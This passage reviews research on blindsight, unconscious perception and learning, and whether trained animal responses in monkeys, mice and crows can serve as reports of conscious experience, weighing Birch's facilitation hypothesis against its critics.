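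Phillips, in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, argues that patients like GY have weak experiences that fall below a very cautious criterion for reporting them. Choosing between two intervals does not require a criterion, so GY could do it well even if he would have said "nothing" about each interval separately. On this view, vision in the blind field also differs in kind from ordinary sight, and patients may not think of it as seeing. One study found that GY's visual field was nearly full when researchers asked whether he was "aware" of something instead of whether he had "seen" it.

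Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, reply that patients may learn to notice side effects of a stimulus, such as their own eye movements. Patients could then know that something had appeared without any experience of what it was. Michel and Lau accept that some patients are aware of some stimuli, especially fast-moving, high-contrast ones, but they base their case on still or slow-moving, low-contrast stimuli.

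Their main evidence is a comparison between the sighted and blind sides of one person, GY. Persaud and colleagues weakened the stimuli on his sighted side until he could discriminate equally well on both sides. He reported awareness on 43 per cent of trials on the sighted side and 3 per cent on the blind side. If he had equally strong evidence of a stimulus on both sides, his criterion for reporting awareness must have been about 1.7 standard deviations higher on the blind side. Michel and Lau cite research suggesting that ordinary observers do not adjust their criteria so flexibly between locations. GY was also just as willing to bet money on his answers on the blind side, so he does not seem to have been more cautious there in general. But his bets distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well there than on the sighted side.

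People can be good at telling two stimuli apart but bad at detecting either, so equal discrimination does not guarantee equal evidence that something is there. Azzopardi and Cowey tested whether GY's yes-or-no answers were as accurate as his choices between two alternatives would predict. His answers were as accurate as predicted on his sighted side and for moving stimuli on his blind side. For still stimuli on his blind side, they were less accurate than predicted, a pattern that Yoshida and Isa later found in monkeys with similar damage.

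Both sides of the dispute explain this by saying that GY's criterion may have shifted from trial to trial, making his yes-or-no answers less reliable. According to Phillips, it shifted because GY lacked a stock of past experiences with such stimuli to keep it steady. Michel and Lau suggest that it shifted because GY had no conscious experience of still stimuli on which to base it. They also ask why a lack of past experience would affect only his answers about still stimuli. Phillips could answer that GY had more practice with movement, but Michel and Lau know of no evidence that patients use their blind field in daily life.

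Michel and Lau also question whether a criterion always reflects only what people are willing to say. They propose a separate perceptual criterion, the amount of sensory activity a person needs to have an experience at all. Neurons that respond to elephants sometimes fire when there is no elephant, but we don't have a faint experience of an elephant each time. Damage to the visual cortex might weaken the signals so much that they rarely reach the perceptual criterion. Patients would then say they saw nothing because they experienced nothing. Rewarding people for saying they saw nothing would produce the same answers without changing their experience, so the answers alone can't show which kind of criterion is responsible.

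### Attempts to agree on methods

In 2025, Stockart and colleagues, a group of 32 researchers with differing views of consciousness, published ten recommendations for studying unconscious processing. Each recommendation needed the agreement of at least two thirds of the group. They recommend using both objective and subjective measures, on the same trials where possible. The objective measure should test people on the feature whose effects the researchers are studying. For example, researchers who want to know whether people unconsciously register that a digit is greater than 5 should ask them whether it was greater than 5, not which digit it was.

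For the subjective measure, 78 per cent preferred the Perceptual Awareness Scale, which offers four answers: no experience, a brief glimpse, an almost clear experience and a clear experience. The scale lets people report faint experiences, but they still have to decide how faint an experience must be to count as none. Most of the group thought that a "brief glimpse" should not count as unaware, but a minority pointed out that someone can glimpse a face without experiencing its expression, which may be the feature that matters.

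The group left nine issues open, including whether to compare objective measures of awareness directly with measures of a stimulus's effects. Most studies don't make this comparison. *Neural correlates of unconscious processing in functional magnetic resonance imaging*, a reanalysis of 16 brain-imaging studies, calls it a statistical fallacy to infer unconscious processing without it. Stockart and colleagues report that several studies that did compare the two found no difference. The effects may have been conscious, or putting both measures on one scale may have made the comparison less sensitive.

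Choosing participants by their scores creates another problem. Some people who score at chance on an awareness test are aware of the stimulus but had an unlucky session. Researchers who keep only the low scorers will include some of these people and may mistake conscious effects for unconscious ones. *Increasing power for detecting awareness* offers two tests that are more sensitive to any remaining awareness in a group. These should reduce false claims of unconscious perception, but they can't show whether a correct choice came from a faint experience or from processing without awareness. Stockart and colleagues acknowledge that there is currently no definitive way to decide this.

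In *Better methods won't achieve consensus in consciousness science*, a commentary on the recommendations, Phillips imagines every laboratory following them. He expects only modest progress even then, because researchers would still disagree about how sensitivity and criteria relate to experience. This disagreement extends beyond blindsight to masking and to studies of people who fail to notice something while attending to something else.

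### Experience that people cannot report

Suppose an experimenter solved all these problems, and a person who was not being cautious scored at chance and said "I saw nothing". This would be good evidence that the stimulus did not reach the brain systems that produce reports. It would show that the person felt nothing only if every experience reaches those systems. *Isolating neural correlates of conscious perception* explains that to report a perception, a person must also hold the information in working memory, and higher-level systems must have access to it. An experience that never got that far would be hidden from the person's reports. This is the possibility of hidden qualia, "qualia" being philosophers' term for the felt qualities of experience.

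Whether to take seriously the possibility that a person had an experience they could not report depends partly on one's theory of consciousness. On sensory theories, such as recurrent processing theory, activity within the visual areas at the back of the brain can be enough for experience. Cognitive theories, such as global workspace theory, also require activity in frontal and parietal areas. If a masked stimulus activates the visual areas but not the frontal and parietal ones, a sensory theorist can say that the person had an experience and could not report it, while a cognitive theorist will say that there was no experience. Phillips points out that both can account for everything the person says and does, so better behavioural measures will not decide between them. Stockart and colleagues take no position on this question and, for their purposes, define conscious processing as having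 an experience that one could report if asked.

A person might feel something without being able to remember or report it, since memory and report are specific brain abilities and we can't assume that feeling depends on them. But researchers learned which brain activity goes with experience largely by trusting reports. If they set aside sincere denials whenever those conflict with a theory, it is hard to see what could count against the theory. Unreported experience remains possible, but a person's denial is still some evidence that they felt nothing if no other measure shows a sign of awareness.

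Persuh (2018), in *The Fata Morgana of Unconscious Perception*, doubts that we should speak of unconscious perception even when people feel nothing. If you ask people to do whatever a word tells them and then show them CLAP behind a mask, there is no evidence that they will clap. Most effects that researchers do find are small changes in speed or accuracy on narrow tasks, which Persuh regards as the remains of visual processing that the mask has interrupted. Even if this is right, a contrastive test can still work, but the subliminal condition may involve much less processing as well as less awareness.

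A contrastive test compares felt with unfelt processing only if people in the subliminal condition felt nothing. If they had faint experiences but were too cautious to report them, the test compares clear experience with faint experience. The human results would then not show what unfelt processing can do, and an animal that matched both human patterns might feel something in both conditions. If people had experiences they could not report, the test compares experiences that differ in access. A match would then be evidence of access consciousness in the animal, but it would not separate felt from unfelt processing.

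These differences matter most for an animal that only ever shows the subliminal pattern. If people who show that pattern feel nothing, the pattern is evidence that the animal didn't feel the stimulus either. But if they have faint or hidden experiences, the animal may have felt every stimulus in the experiment.

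## What can people do only, or better, when they are aware of a stimulus?

Contrastive tests need tasks that animals can do. The tasks described so far, in which people completed word stems or pressed buttons for colours, would be hard to give to a bee. Learning is more promising, because most animals learn and an experimenter can measure learning without asking the learner anything. If people learn certain things only, or much better, when they consciously perceive the stimuli, those kinds of learning are worth looking for in animals.

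### The facilitation hypothesis

Birch generalized this idea into the facilitation hypothesis: consciously perceiving a stimulus "facilitates, relative to unconscious perception, a cluster of cognitive abilities" directed at that stimulus. The comparison holds everything else fixed, including the stimulus and the difficulty of the task. The word "cluster" adds a second claim, that the abilities come and go together, so someone who stops being aware of a stimulus should get worse at all of them. Birch also expects the abilities to go together as an individual grows up and ages, and across species.

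The facilitation hypothesis does not try to explain what makes a state conscious, as a theory of consciousness would. Birch leaves open which brain mechanism is responsible and exactly which abilities belong to the cluster, and does not claim that having these abilities is enough for experience. As with the symptoms of a disease, the more of these abilities are present, the stronger the evidence of experience.

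Global workspace theory illustrates the difficulty Birch wants to avoid. In people, the workspace passes information to systems for speech, planning, reasoning and decision-making. No other animal has all of these systems, so to apply the theory we would need to know which ones a creature could lack and still be conscious. We can't learn this from experiments on healthy adults, because they have them all. Theories with fewer requirements, such as those that locate experience in the midbrain, apply to more animals, but their evidence comes from people who can't report what they feel, including children born with severe damage to the cortex. Someone can accept the facilitation hypothesis without choosing between these theories.

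The hypothesis would still be false if conscious perception made no difference to cognition, or helped only with telling other people what one saw. Anyone who thinks, as Phillips suggests, that all perception is conscious will also reject the hypothesis.

### A fixed package of abilities

Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka had already proposed a more definite link between learning and consciousness. They call it unlimited associative learning, by analogy with heredity. DNA can vary in so many ways that evolution will never try them all, and an animal with unlimited associative learning could form more associations than it could ever get through in a lifetime. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, list five features that distinguish it from simpler learning:

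- **Compound stimuli:** the animal can learn about a combination of features, such as a black-and-yellow buzzing object with a particular smell.
- **Novel stimuli:** it can learn about things that trigger no reflex in it and that it has never associated with anything.
- **Second-order conditioning:** once it has learned that one thing predicts food, it can learn that something else predicts the first thing, and so build chains.
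- **Trace conditioning:** it can link two stimuli across a gap in time.
- **Rewritable values:** it quickly changes its response when something good turns bad, or the reverse.

Birch and colleagues argue in two steps that an animal capable of unlimited associative learning is conscious. First, they list eight capacities that they think most researchers would accept as jointly sufficient for consciousness in a living thing: a basic global workspace, perception of whole objects, selective attention, representation of the world and the body, integration of information over time, a system for evaluating things, agency with a body, and a distinction between self and other. Then they argue that an animal could not have evolved unlimited associative learning without all eight. They do not claim that the eight capacities are necessary for consciousness, so an animal that lacks some of them may still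 be conscious.

This goes further than the facilitation hypothesis because it names the abilities in advance and treats them as a sign of something sufficient for consciousness. It is also a claim about creatures, whereas the facilitation hypothesis is about the perception of particular stimuli. A person might associate stimuli across a gap without being aware of them and still be conscious.

In *Unlimited Associative Learning and the Theory-Light Approach to Non-human Consciousness*, Gottlieb (2024) argues that the package depends on particular, unnamed theories. In trace conditioning, for example, an animal has to attend to the first stimulus and keep it in working memory to learn across the gap between two stimuli. On global workspace theory, that is what it means for information to be in the workspace. So trace conditioning is evidence of experience only if having information in a workspace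 is also evidence of experience.

For Gottlieb, evidence must make a hypothesis probable, and there must probably be an explanatory connection between the evidence and the hypothesis. A man who takes his wife's contraceptive pills is very unlikely to become pregnant, but his taking them isn't evidence of that, because the pills aren't the reason. Global workspace theory connects trace conditioning to consciousness, because it holds that entering the workspace makes a perception conscious. Recurrent processing theory doesn't, on Gottlieb's reading, because it explains experience by feedback within the visual areas and access by attention. Most higher-order theories don't either. They typically require a creature to represent itself as being in a mental state, and there is no evidence that fruit flies do this, though they can learn across a gap of up to 20 seconds. Gottlieb concludes that trace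 conditioning is clear evidence of consciousness on only a few theories, and that the same is true of the rest of the package.

Birch can dispute some of this. Even if experience arises before information reaches a workspace, it might help by giving later processes more to work with. Gottlieb criticizes the argument from the eight capacities, and that criticism has less force against a list of abilities drawn from experiments on people. If people who are aware of a stimulus learn something that unaware people don't, every theory has to account for that. Gottlieb sets the human results aside partly because animals can't report, but we don't need reports from animals to establish what happens in people. Gottlieb's other reason, that the human results are shaky, is more serious.

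### Learning across a gap

Robert Clark and Larry Squire published the best-known results on trace conditioning in 1998 and 1999. People heard a tone and, about a second later, felt a puff of air in the eye. Someone who learns the connection starts to blink just before the puff. In another version, called delay conditioning, the tone was still sounding when the puff arrived. A film distracted some people from the connection, and the experimenters asked afterwards what they had noticed. People who had noticed how the tone and the puff were related could learn to blink in both versions, while those who had not noticed learned only when the two overlapped.

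Clark and Squire measured whether people were aware of the relation between the stimuli. A participant could consciously hear the tone and feel the puff without realising that one predicted the other. Birch also writes that presenting a tone subliminally appears to switch off trace conditioning. Clark and Squire did not hide the tone, so their experiments did not test this, and the facilitation hypothesis requires a comparison with a tone below the threshold of awareness.

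It is also unclear what role awareness of the relation played. People who know that a puff is coming may blink because they expect it, or they may notice the relation because they have already begun to learn it. Attention may also explain the learning. In a later study by Manns, Clark and Squire, one group had to predict the puff and another their own blinks, and only the first group learned across the gap between tone and puff. Gottlieb, following Droege and colleagues, interprets this as an effect of attention, since trying to predict one's own blinks draws attention away from the tone and the puff.

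Knuttinen and colleagues in 2001 and Bellebaum and Daum in 2004 also found that unaware people fail to learn across a gap. But in the experiment by Knuttinen and colleagues, awareness of the relation helped with delay conditioning too, so they did not replicate the full contrast. Some psychologists, including Lovibond and Shanks, hold that people can't learn any association without being aware of it. Birch replies that trace conditioning would still benefit from awareness even if delay conditioning did as well. That is true, but trace conditioning would lose much of its value as a marker. Nematode worms and disconnected spinal cords can learn simple associations. If people needed awareness to do so, we would have to conclude that the same kind of learning can depend on awareness in people and happen without it elsewhere, or else take seriously the possibility that worms have experiences.

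A 2012 study cited by Gottlieb may be a counterexample. Arzi and colleagues found trace conditioning in sleeping people, using a procedure that paired the stimuli on only some trials. If the sleepers felt nothing, awareness is not necessary for learning across a gap. But sleepers sometimes dream, and nobody can ask them at the time whether a sound has entered the dream. The sleepers also did not have to time a blink, so the study may have tested a different ability from the one Clark and Squire studied. Birch distinguishes associating two separated stimuli from learning how long the gap is, and thinks Clark and Squire's results link only the second to awareness.

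### Learning from reward and punishment

In instrumental conditioning, a learner finds out which actions bring rewards or penalties. Pessiglione and colleagues (2008) reported in *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain* that people could learn this way from cues they did not consciously see. Mastropasqua and Turatto (2015), in *Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning*, found such learning only when people attended to the place where the cue appeared.

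Later attempts have found the opposite. *Evidence that instrumental conditioning requires conscious awareness in humans* (Skora, Yeomans and colleagues, 2021) found no learning from unseen cues. The same laboratory then ran a registered replication of the 2008 experiment, meaning that a journal approved the plan before the results were in. The plan is in *Feasibility of unconscious instrumental conditioning* (Skora, Livermore and colleagues, 2020), and the results appeared in 2023. FORRT's atlas of replications lists the replication as failed, with evidence that unconscious learning was absent.

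Skora, Scott and Jocham (2024), in *Stimulus awareness is necessary for both instrumental learning and instrumental responding*, tested whether people could use what they had learned consciously to respond to symbols they weren't aware of. On each trial, people saw one of two faint grey symbols and decided whether to press the space bar. Pressing for one symbol won a token and pressing for the other lost one, while not pressing had the opposite results. People learned about one pair of symbols in plain view for 70 trials, and tried to learn about a different pair hidden between masks. After each stage, they completed another 70 trials with the same pair, always masked.

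The experimenters set each person's display time so that the person said they were guessing. These times averaged more than two tenths of a second because the symbols were so faint. After every choice, people also judged whether the symbol was symmetrical and reported whether they had any confidence, even a hunch. The experimenters discarded masked trials on which someone was both right and confident, and excluded 12 of the 38 people because they had too many such trials.

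When the symbols were visible, people easily learned to tell the rewarding one from the punishing one. Their d′ was 2.90, roughly what an unbiased person would score by being right 93 per cent of the time. When the symbols were masked, d′ was 0.03. The experimenters calculated that this result was about 17 times more probable if nobody had learned than if people had learned as well as in an earlier experiment with barely visible symbols. People who had already learned the symbols when they were visible did no better once they were masked. Their d′ fell to −0.26, which was not significantly different from zero.

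Cautious reporting is less of a problem here than in studies that claim to find unconscious perception. If some people had faint experiences but denied them, those experiences should have helped them learn, and they still did not. A bigger worry is that the masked symbols may not have been processed enough to count as perceived, even unconsciously. The facilitation hypothesis compares conscious with unconscious perception, and a symbol with no measurable effect on anyone is not clearly an example of either. Skora and colleagues answer that people in other experiments have learned simple associations with similar masks and faint stimuli. That is some reassurance, but evidence that the same masked symbols affected the same people would have been stronger.

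An earlier experiment also shows how hard it is to demonstrate both learning with awareness and no learning without it. Skora, Livermore and colleagues (2022), in *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning*, gave 39 people a similar task and compared trials on which they happened to notice a masked cue with trials on which they did not. People did not learn on the unaware trials. The result for the aware trials was inconclusive, partly because some people had very few of them, so the experiment did not show that awareness improved learning. It did find a difference in heartbeat. The heart normally slows more after a mistake than after a success. On aware trials, the interval between beats was about 23 milliseconds longer after a loss than after a win, but on unaware trials the difference was under one millisecond. Skora and colleagues suggest that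 heart rate may respond to errors before people's choices improve.

People often describe habits as automatic, so habits might seem more likely to survive without awareness. Höhmann, Jocham and Skora (2025), in *Habitual control of instrumental behaviour requires conscious stimulus perception*, trained people to take or pass four symbols, each of which led to one of two brands of ice cream. After 400 trials, their responses were almost perfect. The experimenters then announced which brand was worth collecting, so the old response was still right for two symbols but wrong for the other two. A habit should help with the first pair and interfere with the second.

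When people could see the symbols, their old habits interfered with new responses. They were right 86 per cent of the time when they should still take a symbol, but only 54 per cent of the time when they should take one they had learned to pass. They were right 86 per cent of the time when they should still pass a symbol, and 67 per cent when they should pass one they had learned to take. When the symbols were masked, the 75 people in the analysis were right 46 per cent of the time about symbols they should still take and 44 per cent about those they should now take instead of pass. For symbols they should pass, they were right 56 per cent of the time, whether or not the correct response had changed. They tended to pass whatever the symbol was, so the masked symbols triggered neither the old habit nor a deliberate choice.

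Masked stimuli can still influence action. Crump and Birch cite a review by Ansorge, Kunde and Kiefer, who concluded that masked stimuli can trigger a limited range of responses that people have already prepared, such as stopping at a stop signal, while conscious processing lets people form new plans. Unseen pictures of food can also change how people respond to get it. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* (2022), a paper on fish sentience, describes an experiment by Ziauddeen and colleagues in which subliminal pictures of pizza or pie had different effects on people who had already eaten their fill of a food. But those people were following instructions, and nobody seems to know whether the same would happen with an action they had learned from scratch.

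### Adjusting when the rules change

Travers, Frith and Shea's 2018 experiment with arrowheads better addresses the worry about whether a masked stimulus was processed at all. The masked arrowheads still primed people's responses, so the experimenters could test what else people could do with a stimulus that was demonstrably influencing them.

In each block of 100 trials, the arrows predicted where the target would appear, sometimes by pointing to the opposite side. People who saw the arrows learned the current rule and changed their responses when the experimenters reversed it. People who were shown only masked arrows kept responding faster on the side the arrows pointed to and showed no sign of adapting. They also did not learn to rely less on an arrow when it became less reliable, for example when a cue went from being right 90 per cent of the time to 70 per cent.

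This experiment comes closest to the evidence that would support Birch's hypothesis, because the same kind of stimulus had one effect whether or not people were aware of it and another only when they were. It is also the only experiment that Birch cites for reversal learning. The blocks were short, and people might have adapted to masked arrows if given thousands of trials, so Birch limits the claim to *rapid* reversal learning. As in other masking experiments, people may also have failed to adapt because the masked signal was too weak, rather than because they were unaware of it.

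### Linking the senses

According to global workspace theory, consciousness lets separate systems share information, so it should help people connect what they see with what they hear or smell. Palmer and Ramsey tested a version of this prediction in 2012 using the McGurk effect, in which watching a speaker's lips changes the syllable a listener hears. The effect disappeared when they hid the lips from awareness with flash suppression, which meant showing the lips to one eye and changing patterns to the other. Palmer and Ramsey concluded that one sense can influence another without awareness of the result, but that people must be conscious of the stimulus that exerts the influence.

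Two later studies make this harder to maintain. In 2014, Faivre and colleagues found that people could combine stimuli from different senses without being aware of them, provided they had first learned the connection consciously. Awareness therefore seems important for learning the connection but not for using it. Skora and colleagues looked for the same pattern in instrumental learning and did not find it. They suggest that choosing an action without awareness may involve too many separate steps, from recognising the cue to retrieving its value and selecting a response.

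Scott and colleagues went further in 2018 and reported that people could learn new associations between sights and sounds when both were subliminal. The sounds were spoken names, and the experimenters excluded anyone who reported hearing a name. Birch objects that some of the remaining participants may have consciously heard a noise without recognising it as a name, and a noise is enough to form an association with.

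Even if Birch is right, the images were still masked, so people would have associated a conscious sound with an image they did not consciously see. That would fit Palmer and Ramsey's claim if the sound was the influencing stimulus. It would also still support Skora and colleagues' argument that the brain can process masked images far enough to learn about them. Birch calls the evidence on learning across the senses inconclusive. The McGurk effect adds little to that evidence because it involves combining sights and sounds at the moment of hearing, and people in that experiment did not have to learn anything.

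### "Necessary" and "helpful"

Several of these papers have "necessary", "required" or "requires" in their titles, but the facilitation hypothesis depends only on the weaker claim that awareness helps. A single case of someone doing a task without awareness would refute the claim that awareness is necessary for that task, but awareness could still help people do it better.

One solid case of unconscious learning, however rare or weak, refutes the claim that awareness is necessary for that kind of learning. It doesn't show that awareness makes no difference. Suppose that guessing gives 50 per cent correct, and that people reach 55 per cent with subliminal cues and 90 per cent with visible ones. Awareness is then not necessary, but it goes with much better performance. To show that awareness doesn't help at all, an experiment would have to find equal performance in both conditions, with the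 stimulus and the task held fixed. So Birch can accept that Scott and colleagues may be right and still keep learning across the senses on the list. Their result makes the benefit of awareness look smaller or less general, but doesn't remove it.

Failures to find unconscious learning are weak evidence that learning requires awareness. Seventy trials with a masked symbol can't show whether people would learn after seven thousand, and Skora and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that more trials, or a night's sleep, might make a difference. Unconscious fear conditioning is also disputed. *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*, a review of Ginsburg and Jablonka's book, cites experiments in which people seem to have learned to fear stimuli they did not consciously perceive, while Skora and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Mertens and Engelhard as evidence against such learning. The claim that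 learning requires awareness holds only if every such dispute is resolved against unconscious learning.

The claim that awareness helps with some kind of learning is safer than the claim that such learning requires it, but we can infer less about an animal from it. An animal's success would prove it was aware if no creature could learn that way without awareness, but if awareness only helps, success only makes awareness more likely. Suppose 90 per cent of aware learners succeed and 30 per cent of unaware ones do. Someone who began with even odds that an animal was aware should move to three to one after seeing it succeed. Three such abilities would raise the odds to 27 to one, but only if unaware learners who have one of them are no more likely than other unaware learners to have the next. That is doubtful for trace conditioning and reversal learning, both of which may draw on working memory.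 The percentages would also have to come from people, and nobody knows how well bees would learn without awareness.

A cluster that researchers can revise has an advantage over a fixed package, because they know little about which abilities benefit from awareness and new experiments keep changing their view. Birch can add delay conditioning to his cluster if it turns out to need awareness as well, and drop learning across the senses if people can do it without awareness. Ginsburg and Jablonka have less room for revision. Their five features do not logically imply one another, so if animals often had some without the rest, there would be little reason to treat them as a package.

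But a list that can always change is hard to refute. When an ability fails, a defender can remove it, or say that it was not the right kind of trace conditioning or reversal. Birch uses the phrase "of the right kind" for all three candidates because they still need to be specified more fully. Some of this is ordinary scientific caution, and the distinction between associating two stimuli and learning the interval between them comes from the details of the human task. Such a distinction would be more suspect if somebody drew it only after an awkward result. Researchers can guard against this by fixing the list, and the size of the benefit they expect, before they test an animal. They can also test whether the abilities cluster. If awareness helped with several unrelated abilities that did not come and go together, the hypothesis would be in trouble, and revising the list would not save it.

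## Can an animal's trained response stand in for a report?

To compare learning with and without awareness, an experimenter needs to know which stimuli the learner was aware of. People can report this in words or by pressing a key. *A little history goes a long way* (2020) describes how the psychologist Larry Weiskrantz gave blindsight patients what he called "commentary keys", which they pressed after each guess about a stimulus to indicate whether they had seen it. Pressing a key takes no language, so an animal could do it too. But Weiskrantz could tell his patients what the keys meant, whereas an animal has to learn this from rewards. Since the experimenter can't observe the animal's experience, they can only reward it for being right about the stimulus.

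### Monkeys with blindsight

In 1995, Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig published an experiment on macaques that had lost the primary visual cortex on one side of the brain. *Blindsight in Monkeys, Lost and (perhaps) Found* (Allen-Hermanson, 2010) describes its two tasks. In the first, a monkey started each trial by touching a square in the middle of a screen. A light then flashed in one of the four corners, and the monkey earned a reward by touching where the light had been. The monkeys succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time, even when the flash was on the side where a person with the same damage would report seeing nothing.

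In the second task, some trials had no flash, and the correct response was to touch a large white square that stayed on the screen on the monkey's good side. When a light flashed on the impaired side, the monkeys touched the white square, as if the trial had been blank, and lost the reward they would have earned by touching the light. In Cowey and Stoerig's *Visual Detection in Monkeys with Blindsight* (1997), all three monkeys responded this way to a light well above the normal threshold. Cowey and Stoerig concluded that the monkeys had blindsight and not just poor vision. They and a colleague later found a similar pattern in human patients who did the same task.

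The philosophers Christopher Mole and Sean Kelly object that the monkeys might have consciously seen the light in the first task and failed to notice it in the second. In the first task, the monkey has to touch whatever flashes. The second adds a rule for when nothing flashes, so the monkey has more to remember. Mole and Kelly suggest that this narrows its attention, much as people absorbed in a task can miss someone in a gorilla suit. Allen-Hermanson doubts that damage to the primary visual cortex would impair attention and working memory in this way, but agrees that a better experiment would test both responses to the same stimulus in the same setting.

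Yoshida and Isa (2015) came closer to this in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*. They removed the left primary visual cortex from two macaques and tested them on two tasks in the same session. In the forced-choice task, a spot appeared in one of two positions and the monkey had to look at it. In the yes-no task, the same spot appeared on only 30 per cent of trials, and on the others the monkey earned juice by keeping its gaze still.

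The monkeys chose the correct position 94 and 92 per cent of the time on the impaired side. If a monkey notices the spot on some trials and guesses on the rest, half of its guesses will be correct. It must then notice the spot on about 88 per cent of trials to score 94 per cent, and on about 85 per cent to score 92. The monkeys should therefore have looked at the spot about that often in the yes-no task, but they did so only 51 and 58 per cent of the time.

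Yoshida and Isa then showed a much dimmer spot on the good side. Forced-choice accuracy was 83 and 91 per cent, which predicts that the monkeys would look at the spot on 67 and 82 per cent of yes-no trials. They looked at it on 70 and 84 per cent. So a light being hard to see isn't enough to produce the gap found on the impaired side. This also answers much of Mole and Kelly's objection, because the yes-no rule was the same on both sides and its extra demands can't by themselves explain a gap on only one.

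The monkeys might still have held their gaze out of caution, since most trials were blank. To check, Yoshida and Isa varied how often the spot appeared. The monkeys moved their eyes more readily when spots were common, which means they lowered their criterion. Each setting gave one rate of correct "yes" responses and one rate of false alarms, and these pairs trace a curve that shows the monkey's sensitivity regardless of its criterion. On the impaired side, both monkeys were less sensitive in the yes-no task than in the forced choice. With the dim spot on the good side, sensitivity didn't differ significantly between the two tasks. The monkeys weren't especially cautious on the impaired side either. If anything, they leaned towards "yes", though the evidence for this was weaker in one of them.

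This rules out the simplest criterion-based explanation, that a steady reluctance to say "yes" hid equal sensitivity. It does not rule out a criterion that shifted from trial to trial, which is how both Phillips and his critics explain similar results from the patient GY. Nor does it show that the monkeys felt nothing, since their yes-no responses were still better than chance. Yoshida and Isa say that the monkeys may have guessed without awareness, or may have had the vague feeling of something happening that some patients describe. They lean towards no awareness at all, because patients describe this feeling mainly with moving stimuli and the spots did not move. That argument assumes that monkeys resemble human patients in what they feel.

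Bhatla, Cheong and colleagues (2026), in *Acute requirement for the hippocampus in putatively conscious vision*, developed a similar test for mice. In virtual reality, mice ran towards targets on the left, on the right or in the centre. If a side target and the central one appeared together, only the side target brought a reward. After losing the left primary visual cortex, mice mostly ran to the central target even when there was also one on the right. When the right target appeared alone, they ran to the right more often than when the display was blank. By the experimenters' criteria, 14 of 16 mice were blind on the right, and 8 of those 14 behaved as if they had blindsight. Dimming the target did not produce the same pattern in intact mice, which failed to distinguish a dim target on its own from no target. Bhatla and colleagues call the vision that the mice lost only "putatively" conscious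 because they had no direct access to what the mice experienced.

*Consciousness in humans and non-human animals* (Boly, Seth and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes two kinds of research on animals. One assumes that a species is conscious and uses it to study human consciousness. The other asks whether the species is conscious at all. Blindsight in monkeys is valuable for the first because it suggests that the same brain region supports conscious vision in monkeys and people. It is much less helpful for the second because, as Crump and Birch point out, a sceptic will not grant that the monkeys' yes-no response was a report of experience.

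Suppose that monkeys were natural zombies with two unfelt visual pathways. One runs through the primary visual cortex and supports decisions about whether anything is there, while the other only guides the eyes and hands. Damage to the first would leave a monkey able to locate lights that it treated as absent, even though it had never experienced anything.

### The crow experiment

In 2020, Andreas Nieder, Lysann Wagener and Paul Rinnert reported an experiment in which they recorded the activity of single neurons while crows answered whether they had seen something. Wagener and Nieder later reanalysed the data. As Wagener and Nieder explain in *Conscious Experience of Stimulus Presence and Absence Is Actively Encoded by Neurons*, two carrion crows learned to face a screen and hold their heads still. On half the trials, a grey square appeared for 300 milliseconds. On the other half, the screen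 stayed black. After a further 2.5 seconds of darkness, a coloured square told the crow how to answer:

| | Red cue | Blue cue |
|---|---|---|
| Grey square appeared | Move the head | Keep still |
| No grey square | Keep still | Move the head |

The crows earned food for correct answers. The brightest grey squares were easy to detect, but the crows answered "seen" to the faintest ones only about half the time. Since these faint squares were the same on every trial, the difference in answers must have come from something in the crow.

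The researchers recorded 480 neurons in the nidopallium caudolaterale, a part of the bird brain that works somewhat like the prefrontal cortex in mammals. Of these, 262 responded differently to a clearly visible square and a blank screen. Some neurons also responded differently to the same faint square, depending on how the crow would later answer. Of the 47 that did so during the delay, 19 fired more when the crow was going to answer "seen" and 28 when it was going to answer "not seen". When a crow wrongly answered "seen" after a blank screen, these neurons' activity tended to resemble their activity after a real square.

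If "seen" had always meant moving the head, these neurons might just have been preparing the movement. But the cue came only after the delay, so during the delay the crow couldn't know whether "seen" would mean moving or keeping still. A neuron that fired more before every "seen" answer therefore can't have been preparing one particular movement.

In *The conscious crow*, Güntürkün (2021) argues that researchers should treat this activity in crows as a correlate of consciousness because they already treat similar activity in humans and other primates that way. In the University of Tübingen's announcement, *Tuebingen researchers show conscious processes in birds brains*, Nieder says that conscious experience is possible without a cerebral cortex.

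Nieder told Crump and Birch that one crow had about 26,000 training trials on the task and the other about 41,000. A person could learn the rules from a couple of sentences. The long training raises the question of whether the crows were reporting what they saw or had just learned which movement brought food. It does not show that they felt nothing, since people also practise for years to do things they are fully aware of doing.

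### Is it a report or a decision?

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes made this kind of objection to animal research in 2008, arguing that an animal's response might look like a report of experience but depend on information the animal does not feel. She assumes that many animals are conscious but doubts that such experiments provide good evidence for it.

Gutfreund (2024), in *Neuroscience of animal consciousness*, argues that the crows were making a perceptual decision, that is, using uncertain sensory evidence to choose between "present" and "absent". Researchers have recorded neurons that track such decisions in other species without claiming to have found consciousness. A faint stimulus can lead to either decision, so we should expect some neurons to behave differently depending on the decision, whether or not the animal feels anything.

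A simple machine could do the crows' task. Suppose it has an unreliable light sensor, and stores a 1 when the reading is above some threshold and a 0 when it isn't. After 2.5 seconds it detects the colour of the cue, and the colour and the stored number together determine whether it moves. If you show it the same faint square many times, it will sometimes store a 1 and sometimes a 0. The stored number will predict the machine's answer, but it can't be a plan to move, because the cue that sets the rule hasn't appeared yet. The same is true of the crows' neural activity during the delay. The late cue therefore lets researchers distinguish the decision from the movement, but it doesn't show whether the decision was felt.

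The 2.5-second delay is some reason to think the crows were aware of the square. Some human experiments suggest that people need awareness to link stimuli separated in time, but those results are disputed. Yoshida, Hafed and Isa (2017), in *Informative Cues Facilitate Saccadic Localization in Blindsight Monkeys*, also list short-term memory for locations among the abilities that monkeys keep after losing the primary visual cortex. If those monkeys are unaware of the stimuli, an animal can briefly remember something it did not consciously see. Crump and Birch add that the activity of the crow neurons might reflect attention, working memory or the detection of something unexpected.

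Gutfreund also argues that if this sort of neural activity were a sign of consciousness, every active animal would be conscious, because all animals make choices based on uncertain evidence. This argument is less convincing, because besides choosing, the crows kept the result available until they learned which rule to apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence Concerning Animal Consciousness* compares this to a global workspace. The experiment is therefore good evidence that crows have at least a simple form of access consciousness. Gutfreund notes that Nieder and colleagues said it was unclear whether crows have phenomenal consciousness.

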